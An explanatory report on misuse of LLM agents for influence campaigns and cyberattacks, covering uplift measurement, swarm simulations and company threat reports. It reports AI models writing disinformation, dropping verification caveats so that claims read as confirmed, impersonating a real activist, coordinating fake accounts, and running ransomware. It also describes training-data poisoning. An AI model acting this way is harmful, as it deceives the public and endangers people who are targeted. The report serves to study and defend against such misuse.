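# Misinformation and Cyberattacks by AI Agents: How Misuse Works and How Much Agents Add to Human Bad Actors

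## What is an LLM agent, and how is its contribution to misuse measured?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on text and produces text, code and commands. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools and memory, which lets it pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents for programming, customer service and office work. Propagandists and criminals can use them too, because software that can fix code and fill in web forms can also run a set of fake social-media accounts or search a company's network for a way in. It is hard to measure how much agents add to what these people could already do, because they were already capable of a good deal without AI and had access to ordinary chatbots, a simpler tool, before agents.

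### From chat assistant to agent

A chat assistant gives answers, and a person acts on them. Someone trying to break into a server can ask an assistant what an error message means, but that person still types the next command, reads the result and decides whether to go on. An agent does these steps itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and starts again. To act, the model makes a tool call, which is a written request such as a command to run or a page to fetch. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as new input. If the command failed, the model can revise its plan on the next pass. Reid and colleagues note that "plans" is shorthand for producing output that would count as planning if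 a human had produced it.

The software around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the tools, the memory and, where several models work together, the division of work. A long operation produces more information than a model can process at once, so the scaffold stores records, such as which machines the agent has already tried or which accounts a platform has banned, and returns them to the model's input when they are needed. A scaffold can also include checkpoints at which a person approves the next action. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that these checkpoints help a well-meaning operator prevent accidents but do little against misuse, because a criminal will just approve the action.

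Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace LLM agents to advances from 2020 onward, when models learned to pick up a task from a few examples, use retrieved documents and operate tools. According to Reid and colleagues, agents have improved fast since late 2024, above all in software engineering, where a program can check the output and errors show up quickly. Their weak point is reliability, meaning consistent success on repeated trials. Early mistakes compound. If each of twenty steps works 95% of the time and nothing repairs a failure, the whole sequence works 36% of the time. How much the loop helps depends on how well the agent notices its failures and recovers from them.

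Hackers used automation before LLM agents existed, so an attacker without AI still has a great deal of software. Happe and colleagues contrast agents with established tools such as vulnerability scanners, which rely on predefined signatures and need a trained operator to aim them and interpret the results. An agent can choose its next action based on what it has found, and its choices may differ from one run to the next.

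### Influence operations and the attack chain

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what a public believes or does. It may spread misinformation, which is false or misleading content. Misinformation is called disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) describes a chain of ten links that applies to influence operations, hacking and fraud. Operators acquire assets such as e-mail addresses and accounts, disguise them, engage with people outside the operation, and try to keep the operation going after platforms start removing it. Engagement includes any attempt to reach people, even a post that nobody reads. Breaking any one link can disrupt at least part of an operation.

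For cyberattacks the standard model is the attack chain. The version that Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use at Google DeepMind has seven stages:

1. In reconnaissance, attackers gather information about the target.
2. In weaponization, they prepare the malicious code or the deceptive message.
3. In delivery, they get it to the target, for instance by e-mail.
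4. In exploitation, they use a weakness to make the target's system do what they want.
5. In installation, they secure a foothold that will last.
6. In command and control, they open a channel for steering the compromised machines.
7. In actions on objectives, they do what they came for, such as stealing or destroying data.

MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise* is a more detailed list with fourteen entries, including a separate one for lateral movement, the spread from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

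Some stages are harder than others, and an agent that speeds up only the easier ones helps an attacker little. Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a tool and what they would have achieved with the best alternative they would otherwise have used. Let R0 be the result without AI, R1 the result with a chat assistant and R2 the result with an agent. Total uplift is R2 − R0. The part due to the agent is R2 − R1, since the actor could have used the chat assistant instead.

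*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift": researchers at the think tank RAND mean any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties the term to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The word also implies improvement, though the difference can be zero or negative. In one trial cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly on complex coding tasks with AI but believed it had sped them up.

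*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is too poorly defined to measure until someone specifies a model of the risk and the actor, including the actor's motives and resources. A teenager and an intelligence service, for example, start from very different values of R0. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that well-resourced states seeking biological weapons may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that a modest gain can matter more in absolute terms when specialists and infrastructure support it. The same reasoning applies to misinformation and cyberattacks.

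The baseline, the condition with which a study compares the tool, also changes over time. If studies compare each new model only with what was available just before it, every step can look small while the total change grows large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom called this the "boiling frog" problem. An old baseline overstates a new model's contribution by including help that attackers could already get elsewhere, for instance from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A recent baseline is relevant to a company deciding whether to release a model, but a government asking how much worse the threat has become since 2022 needs a baseline from that year.

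### The forms uplift takes

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which raises the speed and scale of attacks. Finer distinctions help because a tool can improve one measure and worsen another. An agent may raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, or it may leave that chance unchanged but finish sooner, which matters when defenders are rushing to fix a newly published flaw. It may also cut the cost of an attempt, let one operator work on hundreds of targets at once, or open the activity to people who lacked the skill for it. This last effect is easy to miss in a study of professionals, because the people it affects would not otherwise have tried.

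Rodriguez and colleagues see the main danger as AI sharply lowering the cost of attack stages that used to be slow or demand expertise, such as finding a previously unknown software flaw, which can take an expert months. They propose tracking this the way statisticians track inflation, by choosing a "basket" of typical attacks and regularly estimating how much AI changes the cost of each.

### A worked example

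The following figures are invented. An attacker has $100,000. A human team costs $5,000 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time; an agent costs $200 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time. In the middle row, a chat assistant halves the team's costs but doesn't change its success rate.

| Condition (all figures invented) | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
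| Human team without AI (R0) | $5,000 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Human team with a chat assistant (R1) | $2,500 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Agent (R2) | $200 | 500 | 2% | 10 |

The agent is ten times worse at the task but produces more successes because it is twenty-five times cheaper. It adds six successes compared with the team without AI, multiplying the total by 2.5, and two compared with the team using a chat assistant, a 25% gain. A headline could correctly report either comparison.

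The attacker can't count on getting about ten successes, however, because 500 runs of the same model share the same weaknesses and so aren't independent. In an extreme case, the agent's method would have a 2% chance of working on all the targets and a 98% chance of working on none. The expected number of successes would still be ten, but the attacker would most likely spend the whole budget and get nothing. If the attempts were independent, the chance of getting nothing would be about 1 in 24,000.

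Targets also run out. If only 100 organisations are worth attacking and a second attempt on the same one adds nothing, the agent's expected total falls to two successes, half of what the unaided team achieves. Those attempts would use only $20,000. A sensible attacker would spend the remaining $80,000 on 16 attempts by the human team, which would add an expected 3.2 successes if the team could find fresh targets.

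Hundreds of clumsy attempts also leave traces. If defenders recognise the pattern and block it after 150 attempts, the expected total is three successes. Once alerted, defenders may be more likely to stop the human team too.

The $200 price may also leave out labour. If checking each attempt takes $300 worth of someone's time, the budget covers 200 attempts and the agent's advantage over the unaided team disappears. For influence operations, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it, so a machine that writes posts for free may save a campaign little. Successes also differ in value. Four break-ins at carefully chosen banks could be worth more to a thief than ten at whichever small firms had the weakest defences.

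### What the evidence can and cannot show

Real figures for such a table come from capability tests, from controlled trials with people and from reports of actual misuse.

A capability test gives a model or an agent a task and records whether it succeeds. In cybersecurity the task is often a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver must find a hidden string by breaking the security of a small system. Other tests use a cyber range, which is a larger simulated network. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model. They estimate part of R2, but they don't measure R0 unless humans attempt the same tasks. Most of them test isolated skills rather than a full attack, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model will score too high if its training data included the answers, and too low if it fails at a step that a human partner could easily have helped it past. Test conditions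 also differ from ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. These conditions are useful for finding out what a model could do, but they are a poor guide to what a casual user would get from the public product.

Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. To isolate R2 − R1, a trial must compare a group using a chat assistant with a group using an agent. Using a control group limited to web search measures a different quantity. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed listed many difficulties. Trials use students or professionals because real attackers do not volunteer. The tasks may not resemble real networks, and finding no uplift along one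 route to harm does not rule out uplift along others. Members of the control group may secretly use AI. A provider may update the model during the trial, and participants who are new to AI may do much better after six months of practice.

The studies' small size is another limit. The median study in the sample had 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two groups and success rates of 20% and 30%, the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 16 points either way, so a trial of that size can easily miss an important effect.

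Reports of real misuse, which come mostly from AI companies, security firms and platforms, avoid the problem of realism. They can establish that a kind of attack has happened. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, but Happe and colleagues cite a ransomware operation run entirely by an LLM in July. These reports do not reliably show how often attacks happen, because investigators count only the attacks they detect, and a rise in the count may reflect better detection. They also do not show what the same attackers would have managed without AI. For influence operations, even R2 is hard to establish. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, observes that outside researchers usually lack reliable information about an operation's aims, so they have no standard for judging its success. Counting posts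 does not help much. Nimmo and Hutchins, for example, describe a large Chinese network whose posts typically drew no response from anyone outside the network.

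## How could agents run an influence campaign?

Before LLMs, anyone who wanted a crowd of fake supporters online had to choose between bots and human operators. Bots could amplify messages and repeat slogans but were poor at conversation, while human operators wrote more plausible posts but were slow, expensive and hard to scale up (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *IO Factory*). If one program controls a set of accounts (a botnet) and follows a fixed script, the accounts post matching text at matching times, and platforms can find them by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent.

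*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) points out that an LLM can write varied replies that fit the conversation, whereas older campaigns filled in templates. An agent can also choose which conversations to join, remember what an account has said before, and change its approach when a post gets little response.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, argues that groups of such agents could turn occasional propaganda into a permanent presence. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time to the response they get, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. An actual campaign might have only some of these properties, so *Automated Disinformation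 and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes measuring the degree to which a campaign has each one. That paper also considers hybrids, in which political strategists, influencers or speakers of a local language work alongside the agents.

### What the agents would do

The best evidence from a live platform is for lasting personas. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments by 33 of the accounts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history. This shows that AI accounts have operated under false identities among real users for months. But the comments were spread over 1,515 threads, almost one per thread, so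 the experiment hardly tested whether a persona can hold long conversations or build a reputation.

The same project used software to tailor some of its replies to individuals. Other language models first inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from past posts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could go further by mapping a whole social network, finding the communities most open to a message and winning followers there. They support this with an argument and some earlier research on networks, but not with a demonstration by a swarm.

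Coordination among agents has only been simulated so far. Schroeder and colleagues imagine one person running thousands of personas that adapt locally and occasionally synchronise with a central node. We can't tell from the Reddit accounts whether this would work, because they nearly always posted in separate threads.

Agents could also adapt to feedback by trying many versions of a message and spreading the ones that do best. In simulations, agents do this slowly, reviewing their results every few rounds. Schroeder and colleagues predict millions of small experiments at machine speed, but this is only an argument. They also say the swarm would need enough signal, and accounts that get no replies provide little.

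They add that agents could imitate people well enough to escape detectors built for copy-and-paste bots, and could stay active around the clock for years, gradually changing how a community talks. Both claims are plausible extrapolations, but the best simulation of coordinated agents, described below, gives some reason to doubt the one about detection.

### The harms

Schroeder and colleagues call their account of the harms "conditional claims", because much depends on how platforms rank posts, sell advertising and moderate.

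The most characteristic harm of a swarm is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. A swarm could post the same view in many communities through accounts with no visible connection, and have the accounts like each other's posts. Readers would then mistake one operator's view for a widely held one. This would also harm collective judgement, because a crowd's average guess can beat an expert's only if people guess independently.

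*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this from an experiment in which people and agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in random pairs. The experiment measured how far the group's descriptions converged. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, agreement was 8% stronger than among people alone, and it formed around the humans' descriptions. When agents made up one third or one half of the group, agreement fell by 23% and 14.5% respectively. At 75% it was strong again, but the group had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but later gave in to pressure to conform. The agents had no agenda, and people don't have deep convictions about an abstract shape, so the percentages won't carry over to politics. But if the share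 of agents matters as much there as it did in the experiment, a swarm could take over a small forum far more easily than a large platform.

Unlike persuasion, harassment can work without changing anyone's mind. Agents could use thousands of personas to abuse a journalist or politician, adjusting the abuse to the target's reactions and making it look spontaneous. By the time investigators recognise the campaign, the target may have left public life. Schroeder and colleagues offer no experiment on this, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one ethically.

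Propagandists can also target AI models by filling the web with false stories, which companies may collect and use to train later models. This tactic is known as LLM grooming. Schroeder and colleagues cite a real case, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so they appear to be intended for web crawlers. The network is good evidence that propagandists are trying to influence models, but weaker evidence that they succeed. It also does little to show that agents add to the threat, since an ordinary script can copy articles.

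Finally, people who learn that much of what they read may come from machines could stop trusting strangers online. Some propagandists might welcome exposure for that reason, and anyone could dismiss a real opponent as a bot. Users might withdraw into private groups, or pay attention only to celebrities and established names. Schroeder and colleagues note one benefit, which is that some of that attention could go to professional journalism. The last steps they describe, which are also the most speculative, are targeted voter suppression and a loss of faith in courts and election authorities deep enough to make "emergency" rule acceptable.

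### Simulated campaigns

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small imitation of the platform X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents played operators who had to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

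The researchers tested the operators under three conditions. Under "shared goal", each operator knew the goal but not who else was working toward it. Under "known teammates", each operator also had the names of the others. Under "joint strategy", the operators reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

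| Average result | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts (ordinary users: 0.61 to 0.63) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (ordinary users: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
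| Comments by ordinary users per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (higher is more varied) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Most of the coordination appeared even when operators didn't know who their teammates were. In that condition, 82% of their re-shares went to one another, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing the teammates worked almost as well as joint planning, and infer that a campaign may not need central command. But according to their appendix, operators in the "known teammates" condition were also explicitly told to coordinate, which weakens the inference.

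Ordinary users re-shared operators' posts 59% more often under joint strategy than under a shared goal, but they didn't comment more, and the audience didn't become more varied. Over 80% of the users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag by the time they had seen ten operator posts containing it, while opponents took longer. The share of all original posts with the hashtag rose from 42% to 54%, but the three shared-goal runs differed so much (a standard deviation of 19 points) that this could be chance.

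The operators were also conspicuous. Their posts resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did, and they re-shared the same material about three times as much. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to hide by varying their output, but these agents behaved alike.

Olejnik and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with 10,000 simulated civilians, 1,000 operators and a manager agent that gave the operators guidance. They ran each of two campaign designs 13 times and matched every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. Their measure of effect, directional lift, is the additional movement toward the campaign's aim:

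lift = (change with operators) − (change without operators)

The operators raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, support for eating insects by 0.13 and distrust of public institutions by 0.34. All three results were statistically significant but small, considering that the platform had one operator for every ten civilians. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed only that the system could work at that size.

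The researchers wrote the rule that moves a civilian's opinion. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, an LLM rates the post, and the opinion changes by the product of seven numbers:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here p is the post's persuasiveness as the LLM rates it, τ is the civilian's trust in the source, u is a weight for how readily that civilian updates, r is a discount for repetition, λ is a rate for the topic, d is the direction the post pushes, and γ is the LLM's confidence in its rating. Doubling λ would roughly double the movement. The size of the lift therefore depends on settings the researchers chose, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

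Other simulations provide less evidence. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a testbed in which 150 of 500 agents spread disinformation, but reported no measured effect. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) found that coordinated agents could shift simulated opinion in a chosen direction and that the shift settled quickly.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of networks of 18 to 42 agents, using 55 policy statements and four models. A lone persuader generally moved the other agents toward its position. When a second persuader argued the opposite, opinions ended much closer to the model's position before the simulation. Political campaigns usually face opponents, so a simulation with only one side arguing probably overstates how much a campaign would change opinions.

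None of this measures uplift as the previous section defined it. Orlando and colleagues compared agents with other agents, and Olejnik and colleagues compared agents with no campaign. Neither team compared agents with a scripted botnet or a group of human operators, which a propagandist would otherwise use.

### What simulated readers can establish

The simulated operators are LLM agents, as they would be in an actual swarm, so these experiments are fairly direct evidence that agents with a common aim will support one another without step-by-step human direction. The simulated readers, however, are only substitutes for people, and researchers have recently checked how good those substitutes are.

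Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six LLMs then simulated each participant. When the models were given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in one direction, although their typical error was between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a five-point scale. When they had to generate the starting opinion from the person's demographics and personality, all six failed. The simulated opinions also changed more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and they drifted toward neutral. Such errors can build up over many rounds, which is a problem for any simulated campaign that runs for 50 rounds.

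Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, gave 12 models the same statements and peer opinions that 341 people had seen. When changing their opinions, 11 of the models followed their peers more closely than people did. False consensus works through conformity, so simulations that use LLMs as the audience may exaggerate the harm they are meant to study. But if simulated readers rarely change their opinions by much, the simulations could also miss the few people whom a campaign converts completely. It isn't clear which error is bigger.

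The results can also depend on details that have nothing to do with society. Ye, Cao and colleagues, who include two members of Orlando's team, had agents play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or defect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that rewriting the agents' character descriptions as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, with the same meaning, reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model, while the same kind of change made a difference of about one point with another. Orlando and colleagues used a single model and three runs per condition, and list both as limitations.

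Checks of these simulations against real data remain uncommon. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that 8 of 29 papers made some attempt to validate how things spread through their simulated networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using such simulations to generate hypotheses and prepare field experiments, which seems right for swarms too. A simulation can suggest that agents knowing who their teammates are matters more than holding planning meetings, but it can't show how many voters would change their minds.

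### What agents do not solve

A campaign needs accounts, and agents don't create the e-mail addresses and phone numbers that platforms may demand. Simulations avoid this problem by giving every operator an account at the start. The barrier may be modest for someone with money. Schroeder and colleagues describe a commercial market that sells online manipulation at very low prices. But the owner of a scripted botnet can buy from the same sellers. Agents might get more use out of each account without making it any cheaper.

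Reaching a wide audience is harder. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this to the limits of human labour, which AI could ease, and note that the agency also wanted to spread general distrust. The figures could also be less worrying, because if most posts reach the same small group, writing more of them mainly gives that group more to read. Agents would have to get better at finding new audiences, and better coordination didn't achieve that in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. This was despite two advantages that a new account on a real platform lacks: operators made up a fifth of the population, and half of the posts recommended to each user came at random from accounts the user didn't follow.

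People who see a post may not believe the stranger who wrote it. The Reddit accounts dealt with this by appealing to personal experience, which Jaidka and Ahmed found in 65% of comments, while only 4% cited formal credentials. Other users can't easily check a life story on an anonymous forum. Where people do check, or have learned to suspect machines, they are less likely to believe a new persona, and the general loss of trust that Schroeder and colleagues fear would make the swarm less persuasive too. Propagandists can instead rely on the trust people place in real users by having those users post AI-written messages from their own accounts, which Olejnik and colleagues call cyborg propaganda. But recruiting and managing those users requires some of the human labour that agents were supposed to replace.

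Platforms can also remove the accounts. Reddit banned those used in the Zurich experiment, though the researchers had finished posting before the forum's moderators made the project public. Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms have a reason to act slowly, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Their proposed remedies, which include constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour and stronger proof of who is behind an account, aim to make campaigns harder to run rather than impossible. Such monitoring would make it difficult for a swarm to spread its posts widely without being detected. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, ordinary users re-shared the operators' posts most when the operators used a joint strategy, but that strategy also produced the most similar posts and the most overlap in what the operators re-shared, which is the kind of similarity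 detectors look for.

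## What have influence operations been caught doing with AI?

Most of the public evidence on how real campaigns use AI comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe customers they have banned and what those customers asked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations. OpenAI described four in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and two in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Four earlier cases bring the total to 22.

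The 22 operations show three degrees of automation. Sixteen used AI for text generation, where a person asks a model for material and then decides what to do with it. Four used automated publishing, where software produces and posts material on a plan that people have fixed in advance. The other two used agents that chose their own actions, such as which posts to answer. Classifying the operations takes some judgement. For instance, one Chinese team asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several platforms, but OpenAI mainly saw the team using it to produce comments and images.

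Both companies rate an operation's reach on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform. Category Two means it spread more widely without breaking out to real audiences, Category Three means it reached several communities on several platforms, and Category Four means mainstream media picked it up.

### Text written to order

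The first four rows of this table come from OpenAI's reports and the other five from Anthropic's.

| Operation | What the AI did | What people did | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Wrote comments and short news articles | Ran fake news pages and set posting quotas | Single-digit reactions to typical posts, but some articles in regional news outlets (low Category Four) |
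| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Wrote articles and posts | Edited drafts and placed articles under an invented academic's name | About 3,000 followers for the largest page mentioned; articles on African news sites (low Category Four) |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US data centres and tariffs | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Chose the themes and ran fake accounts | Little or no engagement (Category One) |
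| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Wrote posts advertising the institute | Filled its website, largely with copied articles | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels (low Category Three) |
| Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Supplied talking points and ran the station | Daily FM broadcasts (Category Four) |
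| Russian state-media newsrooms | Translated and rewrote news | Chose, edited and published it | From about 2,000 views for one post to a television or radio broadcast |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Wrote campaign plans, personas and translations | Used dozens of activists and paid promotion | Spread by sympathetic channels (Category Three) |
| Pro-government campaign in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Chose the messages and hashtags | None outside the network (Category One) |
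| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Wrote dossiers and testimony for the UN | Funded about 300 influencer accounts | Several platforms (Category Three) |

In all of these operations, people decided what to say. The Kenyan operator often gave Claude, Anthropic's model, drafted tweets and asked it only to make them sound more human. In one of the Russian newsrooms, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

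Operators have also used AI for office work. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write job descriptions and a scoring system for the radio station's journalists, then asked it which of them to dismiss. Anthropic counts this among the main changes it has observed, because producing planning manuals, target databases and personnel rules would otherwise require a staffed office.

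An organisation that gets this kind of help from AI can still employ many people. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI, one report described 300 operators working in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The tactics included forging documents, as well as physical tasks that a language model cannot do, such as putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

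Two cases from 2025 show similar limits. In an operation OpenAI called "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game, then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash (The Diplomat, 2025). OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and the UK, apparently run by a marketing company. The campaign returned after an earlier ban and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

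### Automated publishing

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used software that had Claude rewrite real news stories with a political slant, then published the results on about 70 fake news sites. Sometimes the same story was slanted in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. People set up the sites and chose the slant, apparently according to who was paying. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

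In Bangladesh, one person ran a similar system alone, rotating through 29 Claude accounts. A program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 invented headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. The operator targeted rural supporters of the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Matching videos appeared on several platforms (Category Three), but Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the channels that posted them.

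An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician should receive. The dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify them and found no breakout to real communities (Category Two). Much of the AI's contribution was programming, since ordinary software could have run the accounts once someone had written it.

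### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a propaganda site that operated both before and after it adopted AI, which provides a baseline that threat reports lack. The site, DCWeekly.org, posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian network that spread false stories about Ukraine. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media.

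The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original and the published text contained notes from the model. One note named GPT-3. Others repeated instructions to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO, and some showed that the model had also scored source articles for importance. Nobody removed these notes, which suggests light supervision. The site therefore probably counts as automated publishing, though Wack and colleagues could not tell whether a person made the final selection.

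Researchers analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023, before the public learned who was behind it. After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day. Its output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid overstating the increase.

To measure the range of topics, they used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

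H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. H is zero when an article has only one topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose for every number of topics tested. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics on average, which could happen even if the site as a whole covered no more topics than before. The change in sources is better evidence of wider coverage. Rewriting let the operators use mainstream stories that lacked the slant they wanted, as well as translated ones.

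The articles also shifted toward guns and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The wars in Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain the increases. Wack and colleagues leave open whether the operators wanted this change or it was a side effect.

Finally, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from either before or after the site's switch to AI. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.51). Those two figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04, so AI is unlikely to have lowered the site's credibility much.

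This study is the best field evidence on what AI adds to a propaganda site, but it makes an unusual comparison, between AI-written articles and articles copied from professional writers. Copying costs almost nothing, and the AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. AI also gave the site original wording and let it choose the slant. The rise in output is harder to interpret because the operators may have hired staff or changed their plans at the same time, and the study had no similar site without AI for comparison.

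The survey also could not measure the site's real readers. DCWeekly's biggest success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social-media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Wack and colleagues think the many rewritten news articles served mainly to make the site look genuine when it carried such stories. If so, the number of people who read the AI-written articles mattered little to the operators.

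### Agents that choose their own actions

The earlier of the two cases is a business that sold political influence to clients. Anthropic (2025) reported that the business used Claude to direct more than 100 social-media accounts. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. A human operator or a fixed script would otherwise have made those choices, so the model did take over some judgement. But it chose only among these few actions, and it did so to promote narratives that the clients had bought.

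The later case, from Anthropic's 2026 report, involves people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They had a shared agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it that it was now that person, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI agent. Files of standing instructions let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. People still did a great deal of the work. A committee approved material, and correctors passed it on to managers. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and could not confirm how much genuine engagement its accounts drew.

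An operation like this can endanger people without reaching a large audience, so reach is a poor measure of its harm. The operators collected data from more than 500 channels, sorted people inside Iran by city, age, politics and arrest history, and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of those people.

Neither case amounts to the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. People set the political line in both, and Anthropic does not describe agents planning strategy together. But in the hacking cases in the same 2026 report, AI carried out or orchestrated most of the operations. This may be because hacking gives an agent much quicker feedback than posting opinions does.

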